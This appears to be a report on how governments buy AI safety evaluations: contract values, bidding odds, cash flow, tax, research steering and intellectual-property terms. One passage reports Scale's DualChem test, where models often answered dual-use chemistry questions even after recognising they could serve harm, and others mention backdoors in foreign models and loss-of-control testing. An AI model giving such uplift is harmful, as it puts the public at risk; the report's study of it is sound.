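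ITPro suggests that the cyber contract could lead to compulsory audits before developers release powerful models in the EU. The Act doesn't currently require such audits, and developers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. For now the contractors are more likely to supply evidence for individual cases than to run a licensing system. There's no public sign yet that the AI Office has used any of their tests in a case.

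The AI Office doesn't appear to have issued a second safety tender. The chatbot tender was for software to inform the public and is of little interest to evaluators. The known contracts run for about three years, so a successor to the safety tender would most likely appear in 2028, though the AI Office could buy more sooner if enforcement requires it. Until then, evaluators are most likely to get work by subcontracting for one of the existing winners, and specialists in biology or manipulation might approach FAR.AI first.

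The EU also funds research on testing through grants. *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a 2025 topic listed on CORDIS under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, invited projects on better ways to measure what general-purpose models can do. Horizon generally requires at least three organisations from three different participating countries, including one in the EU.

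Nationality matters more for the EU's Horizon grants than for the tender. Britain has been part of Horizon since 2024, so British evaluators can normally receive its money, while American ones can usually join a project only if they pay their own costs. An American nonprofit such as SecureBio could therefore win a full share of an EU contract but would probably get nothing from an EU grant for similar research.

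## Working out what an award is worth

A contract's headline value can be several times what the winner earns from it in a year. An evaluator's yearly income from a contract is the amount the buyer has committed, multiplied by the evaluator's share of the work and divided by the contract's length in years. Subtracting the yearly cost of the work leaves the yearly surplus. Before bidding, the evaluator also has to multiply the surplus over the whole contract by its chance of winning and compare the result with the cost of the bid.

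### Committed money, length and tax

Buyers often spend much less than an award's ceiling. SecureBio's order, the only one confirmed under NIST's chemical and biological agreements, used 11% of their apparent $3 million ceiling. Smarter Society's contract for running AISI's Evaluation Sourcing Fund was worth less than half the maximum listed on Contracts Finder.

The value of an award occasionally goes up. Rethink Priorities' cyber and autonomy contract was initially estimated at £2.5 million and ended up at double that. Find a Tender lists no options for the contract, so the increase probably didn't come from a pre-agreed extension. Still, evaluators should budget only for what the buyer has committed.

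Short contracts are easy to overvalue because there may be gaps between them. Pattern Labs' first AISI contract was worth £293,151 for 12 weeks in early 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). At that rate the firm would have earned about £1.26 million in a year, but its next AISI contract, worth almost £460,000, didn't begin until September. From the start of the first contract to the end of the second one's initial six months, the two brought in about £670,000 a year, roughly half the first contract's rate. RAND Europe's £348,959 for six months, as listed by DSIT, amounts to about £700,000 a year only if another contract follows immediately.

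Value added tax (VAT) isn't income, because a registered supplier collects it and passes it on to the tax authority. The £5 million for Rethink Priorities excludes VAT, but Contracts Finder doesn't always show whether a price includes it. A £545,000 price that included VAT at 20% would be worth about £454,000 to a VAT-registered British supplier.

Tax on profits depends on the evaluator's legal form. US charities pay no income tax on work related to their mission. Rethink Priorities considers all its activities related and set nothing aside for tax in 2024, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025). However, its British subsidiary, a private limited company set up in 2023 to employ UK staff, won the £5 million contract. British companies pay corporation tax of up to 25% on their profits, but the tax is small if the contract price barely exceeds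 the cost of the work.

### A share of the EU's Lot 1

The Commission estimates that Lot 1 of its safety tender is worth €600,000 a year. Six organisations share the work, so an equal split would give each €100,000 (about $116,000) a year. That would pay for about seven months of a researcher whose full cost is $200,000 a year.

The equal split is only an illustration, because the division of the money isn't public. The real split is probably uneven, and the final price may differ from the Commission's estimate. Suppose FAR.AI took 40% as leader, SecureBio and SaferAI took 20% each, and the three subcontractors shared the rest equally. FAR.AI would then receive €240,000 a year, SecureBio and SaferAI €120,000 each, and each subcontractor €40,000, enough for little more than one day a week of a researcher's time.

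Both calculations assume that the AI Office orders all the work, including the red-teaming and uplift studies it can request on demand. If those made up a third of the lot's value and the AI Office never requested any, the six organisations would share €400,000 a year, or about €67,000 each if they split it equally.

The whole tender is also small compared with the income of the best-funded evaluators. The Future of Life Institute reported €9.08 million for all six lots, which comes to about €3 million a year, or roughly a quarter of METR's income in 2024.

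### Bidding against 17 rivals

Eighteen organisations bid for the £5 million cyber and autonomy contract, so with equal odds each had a 5.6% chance of winning. The expected revenue from a bid was about £278,000, but the bid was worth much less because the winner has to spend most of the money on delivering the work. If delivery takes 90% of the price, the surplus is £500,000, and an evaluator that spends more than £500,000 ÷ 18, or about £27,800, on its bid loses money on average.

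The bidders may have expected a contract worth only £2.5 million, which would halve the break-even cost. Better odds raise it quickly:

| Chance of winning | Break-even cost if the contract is worth £2.5 million | Break-even cost if it is worth £5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | £13,900 | £27,800 |
| 1 in 6 | £41,700 | £83,300 |
| 1 in 3 | £83,300 | £166,700 |

A researcher whose full cost is £150,000 a year costs about £680 per working day, so £13,900 pays for around 20 days of work on the bid. A team writing its first government bid could easily use that up.

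The table is based on a 10% surplus, and at 5% every figure in it would halve. An evaluator can count more than the surplus if the contract also pays for overheads the evaluator would have anyway. Management and general costs made up 19% of Rethink Priorities' spending in 2024, and they include the cost of seeking and administering contracts. If a contract covered existing overheads worth 10% of its price on top of the 10% surplus, the break-even figures would double.

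Rethink Priorities probably had better odds than most of its rivals, because it was already building tests for AISI. In December 2024 it won the £545,000 contract for capture-the-flag tests, according to Contracts Finder. The notice misspells its name, but gives an address on the same San Francisco street as Rethink Priorities' tax return. The work ran until September 2025, so it was still under way when DSIT chose Rethink Priorities for the larger contract in July 2025. The earlier award also raises the total for AISI's published testing contracts from about £7.5 million to £8.1 million.

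A small contract with few bidders can be a better prospect than a large one with many. Only three organisations bid for the £950,000 chemistry and biology contract that Deloitte won. Assuming the same 10% surplus and an equal chance for each bidder, it was worth spending up to £31,700 on that bid, more than on the £5 million contract. Bidders can't know how many rivals they will have, but earlier award notices in the same field are a reasonable guide.

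Small organisations also have to worry about bad luck. An evaluator that enters ten competitions, with a 1 in 18 chance of winning each, has a 56% chance of winning none. Unless it has donations to cover the cost of ten bids, it should probably enter only competitions where it has some advantage.

Multiplying the surplus by the chance of winning would never justify applying for a grant that pays only costs, since the surplus is zero. An evaluator can instead estimate how much of its own money the grant would free. If a £200,000 grant replaced £100,000 of donations that the evaluator would otherwise have spent on the same research, a 1 in 13 chance of winning would be worth about £7,700.

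### Paying staff before the buyer pays

Evaluators often have to pay staff for months before receiving payment from the buyer. Suppose an evaluator spends £100,000 a month on a contract, delivers its work every three months, and the buyer pays 30 days after each delivery. The evaluator will have spent £400,000 by the time the first payment arrives.

A year's income from contracts can also differ greatly from the cash received that year. Rethink Priorities counts income from a contract only when it has delivered what the customer ordered, usually a report. In 2024 it earned $1.91 million from customers but received only $1.22 million in cash, because customers had paid for some of that year's work in advance and owed more at the end of the year than at the start.

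Donations often help evaluators through the wait for payment. Rethink Priorities' policy is to keep at least six months of budgeted spending in its main bank account. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, about eight months of its $8.2 million yearly spending, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax return. An evaluator without such reserves should ask for monthly payments before it signs. AISI eventually introduced them for its Challenge Fund.

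### Timing risks

The British government's financial year ends on 31 March. Departments generally can't count on keeping money they haven't spent by then, so they have good reason to finish and pay for work before that date. Smarter Society's and Faculty's contracts both ended on 31 March 2025, and FutureHouse's on 1 April 2024. If such a contract starts late, the supplier usually has less time for the work. The next contract may have to wait until the buyer knows its new budget.

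The US government's financial year starts on 1 October, often before Congress has agreed a budget. A government shutdown can delay new orders and payments, though NIST placed SecureBio's order during the shutdown of October and November 2025.

The wait between the bid deadline and the contract varies a lot:

| Purchase | Bids closed | Result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AISI's Evaluation Sourcing Fund | 9 October 2024 | Contract on 21 October 2024 | 12 days |
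| AISI's study of AI risks to infrastructure | 5 December 2025 | Award on 19 December 2025 | 14 days |
| NIST's chemical and biological tests | 17 June 2025 | Agreements on 14 August 2025, first known order on 17 October | 58 days, or 122 to the order |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tests | 22 August 2024 | Contract on 3 December 2024 | 103 days |

Keeping two researchers idle for 103 days would cost about £85,000, at £150,000 a year each. That is more than a 10% surplus on a £545,000 contract. Giving them donor-funded work in the meantime is cheaper, but some of the team may still be busy when the contract starts.

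Optional extensions can make an award's yearly value unclear. Deloitte's £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests was for 12 months with a possible six more. If the price covers only the first 12 months, the contract is worth £950,000 a year, but if it covers all 18, it's worth about £633,000 a year. NIST can extend its chemical and biological agreements four times but doesn't have to extend them at all. An evaluator that hires permanent staff should count only the first term of a contract. It should also check how much notice the buyer must give to end the contract early, since government buyers can usually do so even when the supplier has done nothing wrong.

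A change in government priorities can end a line of work. Evaluators that specialised in testing models for bias lost a potential customer when AISI dropped the subject in February 2025. Testing for chemical and biological risks has been the safest specialism so far, since all three public bodies have paid for it. But CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, which leaves it little room to keep buying these tests if its priorities change.

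Private donations aren't entirely secure either. Rethink Priorities returned $1.7 million to donors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024, and gave no reason in its accounts.

### How much evaluators earn from governments

Most US charities have to file a public tax return called Form 990. It lists government grants on their own line, but combines government payments for services with payments from all other customers. An evaluator that leaves the grants line blank may therefore still have had government income. The line for services gives a rough upper limit on income from government contracts.

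| Evaluator | Year | Total income | Income from services | Government grants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2024 | $20.6 million | $1.91 million (9.3%) | Line left blank | Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) |
| SecureBio | 2023 | $4.3 million | $18,529 (0.4%) | $0 | Impala, a nonprofit data site |
| SecureBio | 2024 | $7.3 million | $326,249 (4.5%) | $0 | Impala |
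| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | $0 | Not shown separately from donations | ProPublica |

On these figures, governments provided at most about 9% of Rethink Priorities' income in 2024 and 4.5% of SecureBio's. The true shares were probably lower, because Rethink Priorities describes its customers as nonprofits and SecureBio's service income could have come from private clients. METR's share is unknown because any government grant would be included in the $13.6 million it reported as contributions.

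Rethink Priorities' accounts are harder to interpret because in 2024 it was also the fiscal sponsor of other organisations, meaning it received and managed money on their behalf. These included Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Epoch AI lists DSIT on its *Support us* page among the organisations it has received money from. If DSIT paid Epoch AI in 2024, the payment could appear in Rethink Priorities' accounts. Epoch AI states on the same page that most of its income comes from grants and donations, but not how much comes from governments.

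The capture-the-flag contract is hard to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' accounts. Rethink Priorities expected to earn about $445,000 in 2025 from contracts it had signed by the end of 2024, and it held another $176,000 that customers had paid in advance. Together these amounts are less than the contract's value of about $725,000, even though Contracts Finder dates the award to 3 December. Rethink Priorities may have signed the contract after the end of the year, or classed some of the money as a grant.

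The tax returns for 2024 also predate most of the government awards. For later years it's only possible to make rough estimates:

- **SecureBio:** Its order from CAISI and one year of an equal share of Lot 1 add up to about $448,000, or 6% of its 2024 income.
- **METR:** If METR, Epoch AI and Equistamp share Lot 3 equally at its estimated value of €1.8 million, METR receives about $230,000 a year, less than 2% of its 2024 income.
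- **Rethink Priorities:** The £5 million contract would bring in about $1.7 million a year if it ran for four years, the longest that RM6200 allows, or $3.3 million if it ran for two.

Rethink Priorities could therefore depend on government much more than the other two. Its chief executive, Marcus Davis, put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million in *Rethink Priorities 2025 results 2026 plans and funding needs* (2025). That budget probably leaves out the AISI contract, since Davis expected to spend only $25,000 on AI strategy in 2025 and listed no other programme that matches the contract. If the contract is added to the budget, government's share would be about 18% with the contract spread over four years, or 31% with it spread over two. Some of the money may go to subcontractors, which would make Rethink Priorities less dependent on it than these percentages suggest.

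Rethink Priorities' tax return for 2025 will be the first to include any income from the contract. Charities can get extensions until November of the following year, and Rethink Priorities signed its 2024 return in October 2025. Its British subsidiary's accounts may be less useful, because small UK companies generally don't have to publish a profit and loss account.

### What evaluators say about government money

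METR accepts money from governments but not from AI companies, so its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon was unpaid, although developers give it free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI. METR lists AISI among its supporters and says "a small part" of its income comes from a contract to help the AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. That description makes it more likely that METR is working on Lot 3.

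METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its work accurate. It doesn't explain why it considers government money acceptable, and its funding statement sets no limit on how much it would take. The most obvious explanation is that AISI and the AI Office don't make the models METR tests, though that separation is less clear when a government wants its country's AI companies to succeed.

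Epoch AI takes money from both government and AI companies. It lists DSIT and Google as organisations it has a financial or contractual relationship with, and it has built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. An evaluator with this policy has more potential customers than METR, but it has to work harder to persuade others that its findings about those companies are impartial.

Davis's practical reason for limiting commissioned work of any kind is that it can leave little time or money for independent research. In 2025, Rethink Priorities' global health team had so many requests that it spent only 5–10% of its time on research of its own choosing, and it hoped to raise this to 20% in 2026. The commissioned projects covered their costs but left no money for other research. The clients he names are foundations and charities, but a government contract that only covers its costs would have the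 same effect. He estimates that an independent project takes about four weeks and costs $30,000 to $60,000. If an evaluator kept 10% of each contract's value as surplus, it would need contracts worth $300,000 to $600,000 to fund one such project.

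## Judging how government money changes what evaluators study

An evaluator with a government contract for virology tests may have taken up virology because a government would pay for it (steering), or the government may have bought work the evaluator was already doing (selection). People concerned about evaluators' independence mostly worry about steering, since selection does not change the research, at least at first.

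The buyer sets the question in any contract, so some steering is normal. The contract's effect depends on what the evaluator would have done without it. If the contract pays for two extra chemists, the evaluator's other research can carry on, but if the evaluator moves two people off a study of deceptive AI models to do the chemistry work, that study stops, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

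### Signs of steering and selection

| Evidence | Under steering | Under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | The first paper on the subject comes well after the award | Several papers on the subject come before the award |
| Hiring | The evaluator advertises for specialists it has never employed | The specialists are already on the staff, and the award pays for them or for more of them |
| Project lists | A new subject appears while older projects shrink or stop | The same projects continue, perhaps faster |

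Project lists are the most useful of these because they can show what an evaluator gave up. Evaluators rewrite them, so it's better to compare old copies of their websites on the Internet Archive than to rely on the current version. Publications lag behind the research, so a paper that comes out two months after an award almost certainly reports work that began before it.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether an award changed what an evaluator studies. Suppose chemistry made up 2 of an evaluator's 10 papers in the two years before an award and 6 of its 12 papers in the two years after. The award may have caused that rise from 20% to 50%, but the whole field may also have turned to chemistry in those years, or the government may have picked this evaluator because it was already expanding its chemistry work.

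The comparison can also miss cases where government money did influence what evaluators studied. Evaluators read budgets and planning notices, and some choose subjects in the hope of a contract. Their papers on those subjects come before the award, as they would if the government had picked evaluators already working on them. Contract work may also stay unpublished, so an evaluator could spend half its time on a government's question without any change in its list of papers.

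Evaluators that bid for the same contract and lost make a better comparison. If a losing bidder's chemistry share rose from 20% to 40% over the same period, only 10 of the winner's 30 percentage points could be due to the contract. That is about one paper in 12, too few to draw a conclusion from. The losing bidder may also have moved into chemistry to improve its chances, so the comparison measures the effect of winning a contract, not the effect of governments offering one. It's also hard to carry out. DSIT's notice for the cyber and autonomy contract, for example, names only the winner.

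### Scale AI and the choice of chemistry

The clearest case of a government steering what an evaluator studies is Scale AI's work with CAISI. When Scale announced the agreement in February 2025, it wrote that the joint tests might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and AI coding. The partnership's first test, published on 28 October 2026, was on chemistry. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security it should start with.

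The DualChem test has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and procedures for making chemicals. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. According to Scale, earlier tests relied on openly harmful requests, while DualChem's questions could come from an honest chemist or someone with worse intentions. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that can produce something useful or dangerous.

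Scale ran the test on roughly 30 leading models. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

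All these figures come from Scale, which keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't check them. The 50% is also hard to interpret without knowing how Scale marked the answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model could get 25% by guessing.

There are no reports of a payment to Scale, and under a CRADA the government can't pay its partner. If CAISI influenced what Scale studied, it did so by offering a partnership with the government and a chance of later work. Fenkell was open about Scale's willingness to follow the government's interests, telling FedScoop that Scale could build such tests "over and over again across any domains that they care about".

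It's less clear how far the government's choice of chemistry moved Scale from its previous research. Scale had helped create WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge useful for making weapons. Scale's announcement mentioned only the biology and cybersecurity parts, but WMDP also has a chemistry part, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used to assess a new model. In January 2026, Scale published *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Its first author, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, appears to be the researcher who led DualChem. *SciPredict* isn't about misuse, and Scale may have started it after the government chose chemistry, but it shows that Scale could already write chemistry questions with experts.

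Other groups were also working on hazardous chemistry and biology. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) came out before Scale's agreement. In July 2026, *SciHazard* (2026) covered 12 disciplines and criticised earlier tests for measuring factual recall more than realistic misuse, a complaint similar to Scale's. In the same month, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of whether AI agents recognise and refuse risky biological research in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*. Some of these groups may also have had government funding, but Scale might well have produced a test of dangerous science without CAISI's advice.

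Scale Labs' *Papers* lists 11 papers from early November 2025 to late February 2026, and only one has a title about biological or chemical risk. Most of the others are about AI agents, coding and reasoning, which matter more to Scale's commercial customers. On this evidence, CAISI influenced the subject and perhaps the timing of one project, but not Scale's research as a whole.

### SecureBio's virology test

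SecureBio's part in the EU's Lot 1 is an example of selection. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. SecureBio published the test in April 2025, three months before the Commission opened its tender and six months before NIST placed its order. The Commission is paying SecureBio to fit this existing test into its own framework for judging risk.

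The same contract could also change what SecureBio studies. SecureBio will write custom tests for biological threats that existing tests don't cover, and the Commission will have a say in which gaps matter. SecureBio would probably have wanted to write the new tests anyway if they extend the virology work, but if they cover, say, attacks on crops, the Commission will have led it to study a new subject.

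SecureBio also kept working on biology outside the tender. With Scale and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, it studied how well beginners do computer-based biology tasks with AI help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published the results as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Some participants worked for up to 13 hours. In the study, beginners with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet took four of the same tests, and beginners with AI did better than them on three.

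The paper came out on 26 February 2026, just over three weeks after SecureBio announced its EU contract, which is too soon for the contract to have prompted it. But both evaluators already had ties to CAISI, and government interest in biological risk may have encouraged them to do the study. A publication list isn't enough to rule that out.

Governments most likely chose SecureBio because of its specialism, since its mission was biosecurity before any government hired it. It would be more worrying if SecureBio stopped studying biological subjects that no government pays it to work on, such as a threat the Commission considers too unlikely to matter.

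### Rethink Priorities and its testing team

Rethink Priorities is harder to classify because nothing in its published plans for 2025 matches its cyber and autonomy contract with AISI. From those plans alone, it looks as if government money created a new line of work.

But Rethink Priorities has also acted as fiscal sponsor to other groups, so the AISI contracts could pay for a team that existed elsewhere and needed a legal entity to host it. In that case, DSIT chose a group with its own track record, and Rethink Priorities mainly handles administration. The December 2024 contract for capture-the-flag tests suggests that the team was working before the larger award, though DSIT paid for that contract too.

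An outsider could settle much of this by finding out who does the work. If those people had published cyber tests before December 2024, that would be strong evidence of selection. If Rethink Priorities hired them afterwards from other fields, steering would be more likely. A freedom of information request for the order form might show their roles, though DSIT would probably remove the names.

The share of an evaluator's income that comes from government also matters. The AI Office's contract is such a small part of METR's income that it can influence one project but can't easily redirect the whole organisation. Government money could have much more influence on Rethink Priorities' work.

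### What each buyer wants tested

Most evaluators never negotiate with a government over what to study. They see what governments buy and decide whether to offer it. The priorities of the three public bodies therefore affect far more evaluators than just the ones that win contracts.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set CAISI's priorities in June 2025. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. NIST now publishes an almost identical list of tasks, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". CAISI has assessed foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026.

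The change in 2025 was partly in emphasis. In late 2024 the centre had already asked for advice on the risks of AI models built for chemistry and biology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) was one of the replies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the renamed centre. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is fair for chemistry and biology, but the focus on "demonstrable" risks makes it harder to sell CAISI a test for a danger that nobody has yet observed.

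When the UK's AISI changed "safety" to "security" in its name in February 2025, it set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The team's subjects include the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to the UK government. AISI also dropped its focus on bias. Rishi Sunak had included "social harms like bias and misinformation" in the institute's remit when he founded it in 2023, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

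Ten days after the change, Kyle (2025) argued in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and reminded the committee that AI systems themselves might become a danger. AISI still studies a wider range of subjects than its name suggests. Its research agenda lists cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. techUK (2025), a trade body, adds societal disruption and AI's influence on people's opinions. AISI's home page still featured its study of AI persuasion in October 2026.

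AISI's grants changed more than its own research did. Twelve of the 20 projects that won Systemic AI Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, were about AI's use and effects in society. Less than three weeks after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, AISI opened the Challenge Fund for work on security and misuse. The Alignment Project then funded ways to reduce risks from AI systems that act against people's intentions, under the institute's *Our priority research areas*. In 2024, AISI was a natural funder for a university group studying AI in courts or workplaces, but a year later it was not.

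The October 2026 Budget strengthened the emphasis on security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counted more than £415 million for AI security and £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which will study AI's effects on work. The security money includes £165 million for biosecurity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says £100 million of the biosecurity money will go to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This work isn't model testing, and the laboratory may compete with evaluators for the few people who understand both virology and AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget also includes £40 million for a unit to respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. The unit might need outside tests.

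The EU's subjects are the most rigid, because the lots in its safety tender fix them until about the end of 2028. Lots 1 to 4 correspond to the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out for developers to assess. In its opening workshops, a contractor can still influence the choice of scenarios, but it can't change a lot's subject from cyber offence to financial fraud.

### Subjects with few buyers or none

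| Subject | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Several contracts | Five agreements, one known order | Lot 1 |
| Cyber-attacks | Several contracts | A stated priority, but no known order to an outside evaluator | Lot 2 |
| Loss of control | Contract covering autonomous capabilities, and grants | No stated priority or known order | Lot 3 |
| Manipulation | Mostly its own studies | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | Lot 4 |
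| Bias and discrimination | Dropped in 2025 | No known paid work | Lot 5 |

Bias has lost more than any other subject. Among the three bodies, only the AI Office pays for work on it, through Lot 5, which also has to cover threats to free speech and other social harms. NIST's AI Consortium has a group with "bias" in its title, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the group's work as helping intelligence analysts use language models by dealing with problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. A specialist in discriminatory hiring software would find little relevant work there, and NIST doesn't pay consortium members.

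Evaluations of AI's ability to speed up AI research have no confirmed buyer in the US, and NIST's notice from early 2025 has led to no known award. AISI may be covering the subject through its contract with Rethink Priorities, but the published description is too short to tell.

Governments also have little reason to pay for tests that would embarrass them. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in AI model credits, and Britain's AISI tests both companies' models. AISI may well stay strict, but an evaluator that wanted to study whether such partnerships soften a government's judgement would need a private donor. Work on risks that nobody has yet described would also need private money, because a government can't write a specification for them.

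### The case for and against public demand

Supporters of government demand argue that it points evaluators towards questions that somebody has to act on. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale brought skill in building tests to the partnership, while the government brought knowledge of the risks. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it's plausible. CAISI can consult the intelligence agencies on what a hostile state might attempt, which few nonprofits could learn on their own. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the 2025 change in similar terms, saying the institute had focused on security and serious public risks from the start.

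Government work can also keep a team together. SecureBio's three-year EU contract gives it time to hire a virologist, build a test and revise that test as models improve, which would be hard on one of AISI's shorter grants. Evaluators may also gain access to threat information and, if their agreement covers it, to models.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that AISI's narrower scope risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical concerns. Both were criticising AISI's remit, not its payments to evaluators, but for an evaluator that specialises in bias, a narrower remit has much the same effect as a cut in payments. Kyle answered that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias,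 but that helps such an evaluator only if their programmes also buy tests.

The other objection is that commissioned work crowds out exploration. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities bases this view on his experience with private clients, and METR gives a similar reason for relying on independent funding. For example, a buyer would have struggled to specify METR's measure of task length in advance.

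The objection about exploration is more serious for an evaluator that gets most of its income from contracts. Such an evaluator can limit the damage by reserving a fixed share of staff time for its own questions and pricing its contracts to cover that time. It can also state who proposed the subject of each project, as Scale did for DualChem, so that outsiders don't have to infer this from job adverts and lists of papers.

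## Settling what may be published

An evaluator that tests an AI system for a government may not own the test, and may need permission to describe it in a paper. The contract settles both points, mostly through standard terms that the buyer wrote long before it needed an AI test. In a competition, the best time to question those terms is before the bid deadline, because a buyer that changes important terms after choosing a winner risks a challenge from the losing bidders.

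DSIT used the RM6200 list for the cyber and autonomy contract on Find a Tender. For contracts made through the list, the Government Commercial Agency posts the core terms and several sets of schedules, and the buyer fills in an order form for each contract. One buyer's 2022 order form, published on Contracts Finder, excludes any other supplier terms and has "Not Applicable" under "Order Special Terms". An evaluator that wants different publication rights needs its wording under that heading, because its own standard terms would have no effect.

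The order form also sets which documents take priority if they conflict. In Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, the schedules on security, transparency reports and commercially sensitive information rank above the core terms. An evaluator should therefore read the security schedule before relying on the core terms.

### Ownership of the test

Clause 9 of the government's standard core terms normally gives the buyer the rights to anything new the supplier creates, while each side keeps the rights it already had. RM6200, the AI list, may depart from this, since slides published by UKAuthority, a site about public-sector technology, advertise "bespoke terms for IPR" (intellectual property rights). The redacted order form for Faculty's contract is a good place to look for the terms AISI uses in practice.

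Suppose AISI pays for 300 new questions and the evaluator combines them with 200 it wrote earlier. Under clause 9, AISI would own the 300 and have a licence to use the 200. The evaluator should ask to own the new questions too. If AISI refuses, the evaluator should at least attach a dated list of its existing material to the order, to help avoid disputes over which questions it had already written.

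UK grants work the other way round. Under the AI Safety Institute's guidance on its Systemic grants, recipients owned whatever they created (question 18). In return, they had to make "every reasonable effort" to share the results with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. This is a problem for anyone building a held-out test, which has to stay private. Recipients could agree an exception in writing with UKRI, the research funder that ran the scheme, and would have been wise to do so before writing any questions. Partners and subcontractors had to negotiate their own share of the rights (question 6), so a subcontractor that didn't ask could have ended up with none.

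In US contracts, the clause to look for is 52.227-14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases. It gives the government unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so an agency can copy a test, change it or pass it to a rival evaluator. But paragraph (d) also lets the contractor use and publish the data unless the contract provides otherwise. Two other clauses take much of that freedom away:

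- Under 52.227-17, written for "special works", the contractor can't release anything it produces without written permission.
- Under 1352.227-70, the Commerce Department's own clause, the contractor assigns its copyright to the government.

NIST bought its chemical and biological tests under the standard terms for commercial services. Those terms don't include a general data clause, so the rights of SecureBio and the other contract holders depend on what NIST added. The government began rewriting the procurement regulation in 2025, so bidders should check the clauses in the solicitation.

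The law on CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, normally lets an outside partner keep its employees' inventions, with a licence for the government. Paragraph (c)(7) forbids the agency to disclose a partner's trade secrets and confidential business information. The agency may give similar protection to jointly produced results for up to five years. An evaluator that lends CAISI a private test should mark it as confidential when handing it over.

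Article II.13 of the European Commission's model service contract gives the EU ownership of results the contractor creates specifically for it. The contractor keeps ownership of earlier material but must declare it and license it to the EU. If the safety contracts follow this model, SecureBio would still own its Virology Capabilities Test, but the EU would own the new biology questions.

| Agreement | Who owns a new test | Can the evaluator publish it? | Where to look |
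|---|---|---|---|
| UK call-off | Normally the buyer | Only with the buyer's agreement | Core terms, clauses 9 and 15, and any special terms |
| UK Systemic grant | The recipient | Yes, and it must try to | Guidance, question 18 |
| US contract, general data clause | The contractor, but the government can do as it likes with the test | Yes, unless the contract provides otherwise | 52.227-14 |
| US contract, special works | The government can require the copyright | Only with written permission | 52.227-17 |
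| CRADA | Depends on who made it | Depends on the agreement | 15 U.S.C. 3710a and the joint work plan |
| Commission service contract | The EU | Normally only with permission | Model contract, Articles II.8 and II.13 |

### A licence back

An evaluator that gives up ownership can still ask for a licence back, meaning permission to keep using the material. Clause 9 of the UK core terms gives the supplier a licence only to do the work while the contract lasts. A supplier that wanted to reuse the questions in a paper, or sell an adapted version in Brussels, would have to ask for permission.

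An evaluator's best request is for a permanent, free licence covering research, publication and work for other governments. Buyers have a financial reason to agree. If a test costs £200,000 to build and £50,000 to adapt, an evaluator could serve two governments for £250,000 by reusing it, but would have to charge them £400,000 in total if it had to build a new test for each. A buyer worried about leaks might still refuse to license the questions. The evaluator can then ask for rights to the software, the marking method and the statistics on human performance, which it can usually describe in public without spoiling the test.

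### Tests private to the Commission

The European Commission specified in the description of its safety tender that the new evaluation tools contractors develop under Lots 1 to 5 are to be "private to the Commission". The tools are for use in enforcement, and a developer that had the questions could train its model to pass. The AI Office can use the tests to monitor developers (Article 89) or in an Article 92 evaluation, after which the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability (Article 93).

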